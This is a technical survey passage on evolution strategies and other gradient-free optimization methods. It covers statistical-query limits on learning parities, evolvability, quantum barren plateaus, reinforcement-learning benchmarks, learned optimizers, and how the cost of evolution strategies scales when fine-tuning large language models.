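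### Why scores don't reveal a parity

The orthogonality argument that limits the gradient also limits the loss itself. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the right label, which is +1 or −1. The average squared loss is

F_h = E[½(p(x) − h(x))²] = ½E[p(x)²] + ½ − E[p(x)h(x)]

Only the last term depends on the target. It is the correlation of p with h, and the 2ⁿ parities of n bits are orthogonal. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of all 2ⁿ correlations add up to at most E[p(x)²]. Therefore

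variance of F_h over all targets ≤ E[p(x)²] / 2ⁿ

For a network that outputs +1 or −1 on strings of 30 bits, the typical correlation is at most 0.00003. Its accuracy is ½ + ½E[p(x)h(x)], so it typically differs from 50 per cent by no more than 0.0015 percentage points. Measuring such a small difference takes about a billion examples per candidate, as many as the gradient needs. (For six bits, the longest strings in Everse's experiments, the limit on the typical correlation is 0.125, which is easy to measure.)

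Changing the score doesn't help, because the argument extends to other losses, as it did for the gradient, and also to accuracy, which has no useful gradient. Smoothing doesn't help either, because if the scores barely depend on the target, their average also barely depends on it.

The same sum of squares limits how many parities a search can rule out with each candidate. For any network, at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation of 0.01 or more in either direction, which corresponds to an accuracy at least half a percentage point above or below 50 per cent. Suppose a candidate scores 50 per cent on 10,000 test strings, where the typical sampling error is also half a percentage point. If we can trust the score only to within that error, it rules out at most 10,000 of the 1.07 billion parities on 30 bits. Ruling out nearly all the parities would take over 100,000 candidates for 30 bits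 and over 100 trillion for 60.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the general form of this argument, with a short proof by Balázs Szörényi. The argument allows worst-case errors, which real sampling errors are not. But Ke Yang proved in 2005 that even with averages over fresh random examples, the total number of examples must be at least of order 2ⁿ.

A search could also find the right parity by luck, since a network that computes it scores 100 per cent. This takes about 2ⁿ random guesses for n bits. At a millisecond per guess, that is 12 days for 30 bits and 37 million years for 60. Near misses don't help guide the search, because a parity with one wrong position scores 50 per cent, the same as one with every position wrong.

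Gaussian elimination escapes this limit when the labels contain no errors, because it uses individual strings instead of averages. According to Reyzin, few other algorithms share this advantage. Most common methods, including simulated annealing (a gradient-free search that sometimes accepts worse solutions), have versions that use only averages.

A score on a single string reveals that string's label, so a gradient-free program could in principle collect labels one at a time and then solve the equations. But this would be a roundabout way of doing Gaussian elimination.

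### Which functions can evolve?

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, turned this limit into a theory of evolution. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, wanted to know which mechanisms in living cells could evolve in a realistic time with a realistic population. In the model, an organism computes a function r of n inputs, and an ideal function f gives the best response to each input. Both have values of +1 or −1. The organism's performance is the average of f(x)r(x), which is 1 if it always responds correctly and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Each generation has three steps:

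1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current function.
2. Each variant's performance is estimated on a random sample of inputs.
3. If any variants beat the current function by at least a tolerance t, one of them replaces it, chosen at random. Otherwise, the replacement is a variant whose performance is within t of the current one.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class from any starting point. The number of variants, samples and generations must grow at most polynomially with n and with the required accuracy, and t must not be exponentially small.

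Valiant proved that conjunctions, which are true when every input in a hidden set is true, are evolvable if the inputs are uniformly random. Mutations that add, remove or swap one input are enough, and there are only about n² of them. Parities are not evolvable. The table compares the two when the hidden set is inputs 1, 2 and 3.

| Inputs in the current function | Accuracy if the target is a conjunction | Accuracy if the target is a parity |
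|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 100% |

For the conjunction, each correct input raises the score. Even the irrelevant input 4 raises it at first, because it makes the function true less often. For the parity, only the complete answer changes the score.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when an algorithm can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries, which return only the correlation between a chosen function and the target. That evolvable classes can be learned this way follows immediately, because an organism's performance is such a correlation. To prove the converse, Feldman replaced each query with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the correlation exceeds some value, then constructed mutations whose success or failure answers these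 questions.

The equivalence holds under several changes to the model. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends it to ideal functions that change slowly. In 2011, Varun Kanade added recombination and showed that this corresponds to making many queries in parallel. Recombination can therefore reduce the number of generations, but it can't make parities evolvable.

The choice of performance measure affects which classes are evolvable. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) shows that if functions can output any value between −1 and 1 and the score is the squared error, every class learnable from general statistical queries on a known input distribution is evolvable. The process also never has to accept a drop in performance. A graded score can thus be more useful than a count of right and wrong answers. But parities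 cannot be learned efficiently even from general statistical queries.

Practical evolutionary algorithms don't fit the model exactly. Valiant notes that they may start from a fixed configuration, act on exponentially small improvements, or choose mutations by looking at individual inputs. Looking at individual inputs could break the limit, since it uses more than the total score. Evolution strategies also combine the scores of many candidates instead of choosing one candidate. Each score is still an average, though, so the limits on statistical queries apply directly. The model concerns functions with a right answer for every input, and doesn't directly cover tasks like controlling a robot or playing a game.

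There are also proofs about specific algorithms. Genetic programming evolves a formula or program instead of a list of weights. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026) describes results by Andrea Mambrini and Pietro Oliveto for a simple version with one parent and one child. This algorithm needed exponential time to construct the parity of n variables, even when it scored each formula on every possible input and so had no sampling error. For a conjunction, it needed only on the order of n log n evaluations.

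### Barren plateaus in quantum circuits

Researchers in quantum computing have also tested whether gradient-free optimizers succeed where gradients vanish. A parameterized quantum circuit, a rough counterpart of a neural network, applies operations with adjustable angles to qubits, the quantum version of bits. The computer estimates the loss by running the circuit many times. With N runs, called shots, the error is around 1/√N.

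On a barren plateau, the derivatives of the loss average to zero over random settings of the angles, and their variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Takhanov relates this to uninformative gradients, although the average for parity is over targets with the weights fixed, rather than over angles with the target fixed.

Arrasmith, Cerezo and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization*, proved that differences in cost shrink exponentially too. The difference between two points is the sum of all the small slopes along the line between them. If those slopes are nearly always tiny, so is their sum. For m angles and two points a distance L apart,

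variance of the cost difference ≤ m²L² · v

where v is the limit on the variance of a single derivative. Suppose that m = 100, L = 10 and v halves with every added qubit, starting from 1. At 100 qubits, the typical difference is at most about 10⁻¹², and it would take over 10²⁴ shots to tell which of the two points is better.

Wider steps don't solve this, because distance enters the formula only as L². Arrasmith and colleagues showed that the result also holds for two points chosen independently at random. The good settings typically lie in a narrow gorge that random search almost never hits, much as it almost never hits the one correct parity.

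They also tested three gradient-free optimizers on simulated circuits of 5 to 11 qubits. The Nelder–Mead method moves and shrinks a cluster of points, Powell's method searches along one direction at a time, and COBYLA fits a plane to the points it has tried. The researchers stopped each run once the cost function fell to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment measured only how many shots each method needed to leave the plateau. That number grew exponentially with the number of qubits for Powell's method and for gradient descent, and even faster for Nelder–Mead. COBYLA's results were irregular but consistent with at least exponential growth.

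The experiment did not include evolution strategies. Arrasmith and colleagues suggest that these might need fewer shots by some constant factor, but that the number would still grow exponentially. That growth depends on measurement noise. CMA-ES uses only rankings, so it could in principle work with tiny differences in the cost function if a computer calculated them exactly, but a quantum computer can only estimate them.

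Later papers have accepted this conclusion. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) describes the difficulties of gradient-free methods as "fundamentally equivalent" to those of gradients. In *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning*, CMA-ES and another gradient-free method did not overcome the problem, while an optimizer trained by reinforcement learning did better. But the benchmarks had only 2 to 12 qubits, and the paper says barren plateaus become acute at around 20, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned optimizer can escape a fully developed plateau.

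Changing the cost function or the circuit is more promising. A global cost function compares the state of all the qubits together, while a local one checks each qubit separately, like the fitness function above that gives a point for each weight. With a local cost function and a shallow circuit, the gradient shrinks only polynomially with the number of qubits. Both conditions matter, since the test circuits of Arrasmith and colleagues had a local cost function but were deep enough to have a plateau.

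*Search-for-Gradient* (2026) proposes combining search with gradients. When the optimizer gets stuck where the loss is flat, it searches for a region with a usable slope and then returns to using gradients. This can work only if such regions are common enough for the search to find one.

### Verdicts

| Failure | Do gradient-free methods cure it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or discontinuous loss | Yes, if σ is wide enough | Some candidates must reach a different score |
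| Vanishing gradient | Rarely | The output hardly responds to the early weights |
| Chaos | Yes, if the loss is bounded | The variance doesn't grow with the Jacobians, but it does grow with d |
| Bad conditioning | CMA-ES does in small search spaces; plain evolution strategies don't | Round noise leaves the condition number unchanged |
| Uninformative gradient | No | The average loss is also nearly the same for every target |
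| Barren plateau | No | Cost differences also shrink exponentially |

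## How have evolution strategies done in control, games and learned optimizers?

Reinforcement learning suits evolution strategies (ES) unusually well because the standard methods can't differentiate the environment either, so they also have to estimate their gradients from random trials. ES does far worse in supervised learning, where backpropagation computes the gradient directly. In preliminary tests on MNIST digits, Salimans and colleagues found ES up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

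### Walking in ten minutes

Salimans and colleagues tested ES on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on Atari games. The robots' policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The policy for HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 inputs and 6 motor commands, therefore had about 5,700 weights.

"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" compared ES with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a policy-gradient method and the forerunner of PPO, on identical networks. TRPO trained for 5 million time steps. The table gives the number of steps ES needed to make the same progress, divided by the number TRPO needed.

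| Task | A quarter of TRPO's progress | All of TRPO's progress |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Balancing a double pole | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 7.88 |

ES was ahead early in every task, but on Hopper and Walker2d it needed seven to eight times as much data to reach TRPO's final score.

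The best-known result is for Humanoid, a harder walking task in three dimensions. ES took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores. A3C typically took about 10 hours on 32 cores. ES on the large cluster used 240 core-hours and A3C used 320, so ES was only slightly more efficient. Its main advantage was that it ran 66 times faster on 80 times as many cores, because the machines exchange only scores. Salimans and colleagues found A3C hard to spread across many machines, though they acknowledge that more engineering might help.

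Some of the humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO. These gaits scored between 70 and 100 per cent of the best result.

Later papers disagree about the population size in this experiment. Sarkar and colleagues say the largest population Salimans and colleagues used was 1,440, but the original paper gives that as the number of cores and doesn't state a population size. Lehman and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per update and said their settings matched those of the original Humanoid experiment. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also used 10,000 samples per generation on Humanoid. The larger figure is therefore more likely, and would mean that each core ran about seven episodes per update.

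On Atari, ES trained the same convolutional network as A3C on 51 games, scoring higher on 23 and lower on 28. ES used 1 billion game frames and A3C used 320 million, but both used about the same amount of computation because ES has no backward pass. ES training took an hour on 720 cores, compared with a day on 32 cores for A3C. The differences on some games were large. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552.

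ES didn't work on Atari at first. In some games, a randomly perturbed network tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen, so the candidates' scores were little use for guiding the search. Virtual batch normalization fixed this by rescaling the numbers inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of screens, which makes an untrained network respond more strongly to small differences between screens. For the hopping and swimming robots, rounding each motor command to one of ten levels had a similar effect.

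Evolution strategies still failed at Montezuma's Revenge. A player who presses buttons at random occasionally finds the key on the first level, but a network with random weights almost never does.

### One perturbation per episode

Policy-gradient methods explore by adding randomness to every action. If a robot takes 1,000 random actions and then receives one total score, it is hard to tell which ones helped. ES perturbs the weights once, before the episode starts, so the robot behaves consistently throughout.

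To estimate the gradient, REINFORCE multiplies the total reward by the sum of ∇log p(a) over all the actions. Each step adds another random term, so the variance of this sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T. ES multiplies the total reward by ε/σ, whose variance doesn't depend on T.

A linear policy makes the comparison concrete. Suppose it has n inputs of typical size 1 and p motor commands, so it has d = np weights. Weight noise of scale σ changes each command by about σ√n. Give REINFORCE action noise of the same size. Each step then contributes np/(σ√n)² = p/σ² to the average squared length of the sum, and the totals are

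weight noise: d/σ²

action noise: pT/σ²

A linear policy for HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and 6 motor commands, so it has 17 × 6 = 102 weights. Over 1,000 steps, pT is 6,000, and action noise gives about 59 times the variance that weight noise does. Over 10 steps, pT is only 60, and action noise is slightly better. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) similarly compares searching 6,000 dimensions of actions with searching 17 dimensions of weights. Those numbers fit HalfCheetah, except that 17 is the number of weights for each motor command and the whole policy has 102.

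This calculation assumes that the reward depends only weakly on any single action. It also leaves out the usual ways of reducing noise in policy gradients, such as using a critic or discounting, which gives less weight to rewards that come long after an action. Both methods can bias the gradient when actions have lasting effects, though Salimans and colleagues consider discounting essential to the success of policy gradients on Atari. They recommend ES when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good critic is available.

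They tested how episode length affects learning on Pong by changing the frame-skip, the number of frames for which the game repeats each action. With a frame-skip of 1, the player makes about four times as many decisions per game as with 4. ES learned in around 100 updates at every setting from 1 to 4.

### When is it better to perturb actions?

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, worked out how many samples each kind of search needs. Their action-space method changes one action at a random moment in the episode, measures the effect on the later reward, and uses backpropagation to work out how the weights should change. To bring the squared length of the gradient below δ, the number of samples needed is at most of order

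weight space: d²/δ³

action space: p²T⁴/δ⁴

assuming that the total reward stays bounded however long the episode is. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the first limit by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the episode length multiplies the second by 16 and leaves the first unchanged. But these are upper limits, so they don't prove that either method really needs that many samples.

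Another advantage of weight-space search in this analysis is that it can use mirrored pairs. Mirroring actions would require returning to exactly the same state to try the opposite change, which isn't possible in a random environment.

The experiments matched the prediction. In the first, a convolutional network with 21,840 weights classified pictures of digits, and its only feedback was whether each answer was right. Each picture was thus an episode of one step with one action. REINFORCE learned faster than ARS, the weight-space method. In a linear regression task, adding inputs slowed ARS down but not REINFORCE.

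Vemula and colleagues then trained linear policies for Swimmer and HalfCheetah with different episode lengths, giving both methods the same number of time steps. Action-space search was better for short episodes, and ARS was clearly better for long ones, up to the maximum of 200 steps. Their action-space method was very simple and had no critic, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show whether ES beats a modern method such as PPO.

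### Robots that need only a linear policy

The small number of weights in a linear policy clearly helps ES. The surprise was how much such a policy can do. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, removed the neural network altogether and made each motor command a weighted sum of the robot's inputs. Their method, ARS, uses mirrored pairs of perturbations like ES, with three additions:

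- It divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards.
- It shifts and rescales every input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- In some versions, it uses only the pairs in which at least one candidate scored well.

The second addition matters most for Humanoid, which ARS could not train without it. If one input lies between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1, changing both weights by the same amount affects the robot's actions far more through the first input. Rescaling the inputs corrects for this, much as whitening does for gradient descent.

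The table shows how many million time steps each method needed to reach the same score. The ES and TRPO figures come from Salimans and colleagues.

| Robot | ARS, linear policy | ES, neural network | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Walker2d | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

ARS needed much less data than ES on all four robots, and less than TRPO on three. On Humanoid, it found linear policies that scored over 11,500, the highest score reported until then. In half of 100 runs on 48 cores, it took at most 21 minutes to reach 6,000 points, the target Salimans and colleagues had used. That is about 17 core-hours, compared with 240 for ES.

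The robots didn't need neural networks, so the earlier success of ES is weaker evidence about such networks than it seemed. Mania and colleagues also found a problem with the scores. The standard Humanoid task gives 5 points for every step in which the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps gets almost 5,000 points. Earlier papers had used targets of 2,500 and 5,280. ARS often got stuck on standing still, so Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training and put it back for the final evaluation.

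ARS has weaknesses too. In the 100-run test, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most robots but only 20 per cent of the time on Walker2d. The settings for the table above were tuned on the same three random seeds that produced the results. SAC (soft actor-critic), a gradient-based method that reuses old data, reached about 11,500 on HalfCheetah after 10 million steps, while ARS reached 5,024.

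A later study, *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, trained linear policies with three evolution strategies: CMA-ES, its separable version, and a simpler one that adapts only the step size. It compared them with DQN, PPO and SAC, each trained with both a linear policy and its usual network. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the evolution strategies found a solution within the first few iterations, essentially by random sampling. The gradient-based methods needed around 200,000 steps with their usual networks and never found a good linear policy.

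Results on the MuJoCo robots were mixed. ES won on Swimmer, while SAC won easily on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, several ES runs found a linear policy that scored around 8,000, higher than SAC's best, but other runs failed. ES could use up to ten times as many time steps as the gradient-based methods. Adapting only the step size was often enough, which fits the finding that CMA-ES had no advantage over simpler strategies when fine-tuning language models.

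The study also trained linear policies on nine Atari games, using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of the screen. On Space Invaders, a policy with 768 weights scored 1,972 on average, while DQN, with about 1.5 million weights, has a published score of 1,976. ES beat DQN's published scores on Atlantis and Boxing and lost on the other seven games. The comparison is uneven because DQN had to learn to interpret the picture, while the console's memory may already contain useful quantities such as positions.

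The study suggests that gradient-based methods may struggle to find linear policies because the fitness landscape has many peaks, but that can't be true of gradient-based methods in general. In the comparison by Mania and colleagues, a natural policy-gradient method published by Aravind Rajeswaran and others in 2017 trained good linear policies for all six robots.

### Combining evolution with gradients

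ES normally uses each episode for a single update and then discards it. Methods such as SAC store every step in a replay buffer and reuse it for many updates. Hybrids try to combine this efficient use of data with the broader exploration of a population. *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022) surveys these hybrids.

In 2018, Shauharda Khadka and Kagan Tumer introduced one of the best-known hybrids, evolutionary reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm evolves a population of policies, and all their experience goes into a replay buffer. A gradient-based method trains one extra policy from the buffer, and the algorithm regularly copies this policy into the population, where it produces offspring if it does well and selection removes it if it does badly.

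In the same year, Aloïs Pourchot and Olivier Sigaud's CEM-RL combined the two more closely. It draws ten policies from a Gaussian search distribution and improves half of them with gradients from TD3, a method that uses a replay buffer and critics. It then scores all ten and moves the distribution towards the best five. After a million time steps, CEM-RL scored about 24 per cent higher than TD3 alone on Walker2d, 11 per cent higher on HalfCheetah and 6 per cent higher on Ant. Evolution alone did far worse on all three. On Swimmer, however, evolution alone scored about 350, TD3 about 60 and CEM-RL only 75, so bad gradients can also make a population do worse.

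Gradients can also guide the perturbations. Guided evolution strategies, which Niru Maheswaranathan and others introduced in 2019, stretch the search distribution along recent gradients that may be biased or only roughly right. The search still covers other directions, so it can correct for a misleading gradient. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), another survey, describes a trust-region version of ES that saves data without gradients by reusing existing samples.

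### Training an optimizer

A natural use for ES is training learned optimizers, which are networks that update another network's weights. Each evaluation is a whole training run, often thousands of steps long. Differentiating through a run that long can make the gradients explode, and using a shorter run makes them biased.

In 2019, Luke Metz and others trained learned optimizers by combining gradient estimates from backpropagation and ES, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. On the task they were trained for, these optimizers trained small convolutional networks faster than carefully tuned standard methods, even counting the extra time it takes to run the learned optimizer.

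In 2022, Metz and others at Google published VeLO, an attempt to train one optimizer for almost any network. They trained it with ES, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation, which would take one of Google's AI chips more than 300 years. Without any tuning, VeLO was over four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on about half of a set of 83 tasks. The researchers warned that it worked less well on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than 200,000 steps.

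In 2023, Fady Rezk and others independently tested VeLO on a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, with much less favourable results. They found that VeLO did have an important setting that needed tuning, and that it reduced the training loss no faster than competing optimizers. ES had made it possible to train a learned optimizer on a very large scale, but that optimizer was not clearly better than existing ones.

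### Keeping track of old perturbations

Plain ES can make an update only after a whole training run. To update sooner, one can divide the run into short windows, draw new noise for each window and use only that window's score. But this brings back the bias of truncated backpropagation, because each update leaves out how earlier perturbations changed the window's starting state.

Paul Vicol, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein solved this problem in 2021 with persistent evolution strategies. Each candidate keeps its own state from one window to the next and draws new noise εᵢ in window i. The fitness F_w of window w can depend on all the noise up to that point. By the usual ES formula, its slope with respect to the weights used in window i is E[F_w εᵢ]/σ. The unperturbed weights are the same in every window, so the total slope is the sum of these terms:

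E[F_w · (ε₁ + ε₂ + ... + ε_w)] / σ

The algorithm therefore only has to store a running sum of each candidate's noise. It multiplies each window's fitness by that sum and can update the weights immediately.

In the earlier example, an action raises the next reward at a rate of 1 and lowers the reward 50 steps later at a rate of 3. If each window is 20 steps long and the action comes at the start of the first, the later effect falls in the third. Truncated ES multiplies the third window's fitness by ε₃, which had no influence on the action, so the later effect averages out to zero and the estimate is +1. Persistent ES multiplies it by the running sum, which still contains ε₁, so its estimate includes the −3 and gives the correct total of −2.

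The drawback is that the noise accumulates. After 100 windows, the running sum has 100 times the variance of a single perturbation. Policy gradients have the same problem with long episodes, except that their noise enters at every step instead of once per window.

Noise-reuse evolution strategies, which Oscar Li and others introduced in 2023, avoid this by keeping the same ε for the whole run. They multiply each window's fitness by that one ε, so the variance of the noise factor no longer grows with the number of windows. Li and others proved that this reduces the variance under certain assumptions, and found that it trained learned optimizers faster than persistent ES. Vicol and others published a very similar method, ES-Single, that year. All three methods are exactly unbiased only if the weights stay fixed throughout a run. In practice the weights change after every window, so a candidate's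 state partly reflects older weights.

### Learning what to optimize

ES can also search for a better training objective for reinforcement learning. Each candidate is a loss function with adjustable parameters. A gradient-based method trains an agent with that loss, and the candidate's fitness is the reward the trained agent achieves. ES doesn't have to differentiate through the agent's training.

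Rein Houthooft and others used this approach in 2018 for evolved policy gradients, which *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes as a way to learn policies across different tasks. In 2022, Chris Lu and others used ES to learn a replacement for the part of PPO's objective that limits how far the policy can move in one update. They then studied the learned function and wrote a simple formula that behaves like it. Both the function and the formula worked well on robot tasks that had not been part of the search. The formula can be used without running ES again.

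### Recent results on agents and robots

EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes ES faster by using low-rank perturbations, which take less computation. They compared it with standard ES on 16 reinforcement learning environments, and it did better on 7, about equally well on 7 and worse on 2. So the low-rank perturbations seem to reduce performance little or not at all, at least on tasks of this kind.

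*Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers decided against perturbing the weights because there are too many of them and because even a small change could make a real robot move dangerously.

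Their method, Online-ES, perturbs the planned movement instead. The models they studied start from random noise, so the same instruction can produce several different movements, some successful and some not. Online-ES proceeds as follows:

1. Generate several movements τ for the same task.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each to get a changed movement τ′.
3. Carry out τ′ and give it a score of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.
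4. Multiply the squared distance between τ and τ′ by the score, and use backpropagation to reduce the result.

The last step pulls the model towards the changed movement after a success and pushes it away after a failure. For example, if the robot grasps a cup after the noise moves its hand 1 centimetre to the left, the model learns to reach slightly further left.

Yao and colleagues report improvements comparable to those from reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots, without training a critic. The method needs a task that the experimenters can reset and repeat. It still uses backpropagation to update the weights from the better movements, so it is not gradient-free. It explores in what Vemula and colleagues call action space. According to their analysis, this kind of exploration is preferable when a policy has a huge number of weights and few actions to choose.

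## How does the cost grow with the number of parameters?

According to an analysis by Vemula and colleagues, evolution strategies (ES) should do badly on networks with a huge number of weights. But researchers have used ES to fine-tune language models with 7 billion weights, with only 30 candidates per update. The most likely explanation is that the computation ES needs depends less on the number of weights, d, than on how many directions of the loss landscape are noticeably curved. The evidence for this is mostly indirect.

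### The classical limit

On the loss ½‖w‖², gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. A random-direction method picks a random line through the current point and moves to the lowest point on it. With d weights, the part of the gradient along that line has, on average, 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so each step removes an average of 1/d of the loss. With a million weights, it takes about a million steps to reduce the loss to 37 per cent of its starting value. Trying several directions per step reduces the number of steps, but the number of network runs stays about the same.

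*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011; journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny, 2017) proved that, with d parameters, a method using random directions usually needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent on convex functions, which have no false minima. The method's estimate of the gradient is right on average, but its average squared length is about d times that of the gradient, so the learning rate must be about d times smaller to avoid overshooting.

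No method that uses only function values can avoid this factor on every convex problem. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), by John Duchi and others, proved that reaching an error of e takes on the order of d/e² steps if the method can score two candidates on the same random data, and d²/e² if it can score only one. This is a good reason to score both members of a mirrored pair on the same examples.

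Random errors in the scores also increase the number of evaluations needed. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012), by Kevin Jamieson, Robert Nowak and Ben Recht, proved that with noisy scores the error can't shrink faster than 1/√T after T evaluations, even on a well-behaved, bowl-shaped function. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many evaluations. Gradient descent with noisy gradients needs only about 10 times as many steps there.

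These are worst-case limits, and the landscape of a particular network may be much easier.

### Signal and noise in one update

Dailey and colleagues calculated how much of an ES update points in a useful direction. Their update converts the scores to z-scores zᵢ and adds (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ to the weights, where α is the learning rate.

1. Split each perturbation into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it: εᵢ = uᵢv + pᵢ. Here v is the gradient scaled to length 1, and uᵢ is a standard Gaussian number.
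2. If the fitness is linear over the range of the perturbations, only uᵢ affects the score, so the z-score is simply uᵢ.
3. Along the gradient, the update is α times the average of uᵢ², which is α on average. This is the signal.
4. Perpendicular to the gradient, the update is α times the average of N terms uᵢpᵢ. Each has an average squared length of d − 1, and they point in unrelated directions, so their average has a typical length of √((d − 1)/N). This is the noise.

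signal: α

noise: α√((d − 1)/N)

Adding candidates reduces the noise without changing the signal. With 7 billion weights and 30 candidates, the noise is about 15,000 times as long as the signal, and the update is 89.996 degrees away from the gradient. Making the noise and the signal equal in length would take 7 billion candidates.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had earlier measured this on a network with 3.3 million weights as it learned to recognize MNIST digits. They compared each ES update with the gradient computed from the same 50 images. With 10,000 candidates, the correlation averaged 3.9 per cent. For a perfectly linear fitness function, the formulas above give 5.5 per cent.

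After 2,000 updates, the network recognized 97.0 per cent of the test images, compared with 98.7 per cent for backpropagation. Ordinary training is noisy too, since gradients from two batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to backpropagation's gradient until its correlation with the true gradient matched that of ES. The two learning curves were almost identical, even in their small fluctuations. Because the noisy version ran much faster, the researchers could use it to predict how well ES would do with larger populations. With a correlation of 20 per cent, training reached 98.99 per cent accuracy after 40,000 updates, almost the same as the 99.11 per cent from ordinary training. Reaching that correlation took about 274,000 candidates. Each candidate needs one forward pass, and backpropagation takes about as much computation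 as three, so ES would need roughly 90,000 times as much computation per update.

Adding up the perturbations also takes longer as networks grow. With 10,000 candidates, the sum took one machine about 90 seconds per update. When each candidate changed only 5,000 of the weights, the sum took 1.4 seconds, but ES needed 50,000 candidates to reach the same accuracy.

### What the noise costs

On a perfectly even slope, moving sideways doesn't change the height, so the noise does no harm. It does harm where the landscape curves. Let K be the sum of the curvatures in all d directions, counted as positive where the fitness bends downwards. Leaving out smaller terms, Dailey and colleagues' formula for the average gain from one update is

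gain ≈ α‖∇F‖ − α²K/(2N)

where ‖∇F‖ is the length of the gradient of the fitness. Take their settings for language models, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, and suppose that the gradient has length 1. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and all the others are flat, K is 100. The signal gains 0.0005, and the noise costs less than a thousandth of that. If all 7 billion directions have a curvature of 1, the noise costs 29 and the update is a disaster.

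The formula also shows where the classical factor of d comes from. The best learning rate is N‖∇F‖/K, which gives a gain of N‖∇F‖²/(2K). Gradient descent can count on a gain of ‖∇F‖²/(2L), where L is the largest curvature. ES therefore needs about r/N times as many updates, where

r = K/L

is called the effective rank. (This holds while N is well below r.) In a round bowl, every direction has the same curvature, so r equals d. In a landscape with 100 equally curved directions and no others, r is 100 however many weights the network has.

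Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, proved a similar result for general losses with a low effective rank near the current weights. They wanted to explain why their method, MeZO, can fine-tune language models with one mirrored pair of perturbations per update. MeZO worked on models with up to 66 billion weights. On a model with 350 million weights, they ran MeZO for 100,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 1,000. On one with 13 billion, they ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 625. These were fixed budgets, so their ratios don't measure the slowdown exactly, but the ratios are far smaller than d.

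MeZO also did not become much faster when it trained only a small set of added weights, such as low-rank adapters. This suggests that training time is not proportional to the number of trained weights, since it would then have been much shorter.

The flat directions have to be extremely flat, because even a curvature of one millionth in each of 7 billion directions adds 7,000 to K, far more than the 100 steep directions in the example add. Malladi and colleagues thought measuring the effective rank of a large language model would take too much computation, so they relied on studies of other networks, which found many curvatures close to zero and a few large ones.

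### Better weights from worse candidates

Curvature also explains how a network can improve while every candidate does worse than the current weights. Dailey and colleagues studied this most closely in a language model with 7 billion weights, which they trained for 500 updates on 4 × 4 Sudoku and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each candidate answered all 800 training problems. They also saw this when they trained a small image classifier on MNIST from random weights, with 16 candidates per update.

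In each case, many candidates beat the current weights at first, but partway through training almost none did. To find out why, the researchers perturbed saved versions of the language model, each in 300 random directions and at several values of σ. In the original model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but hardly changed their average. After 100 updates, larger perturbations reliably lowered the average. By the end of Sudoku training, candidates at the usual σ of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the current weights.

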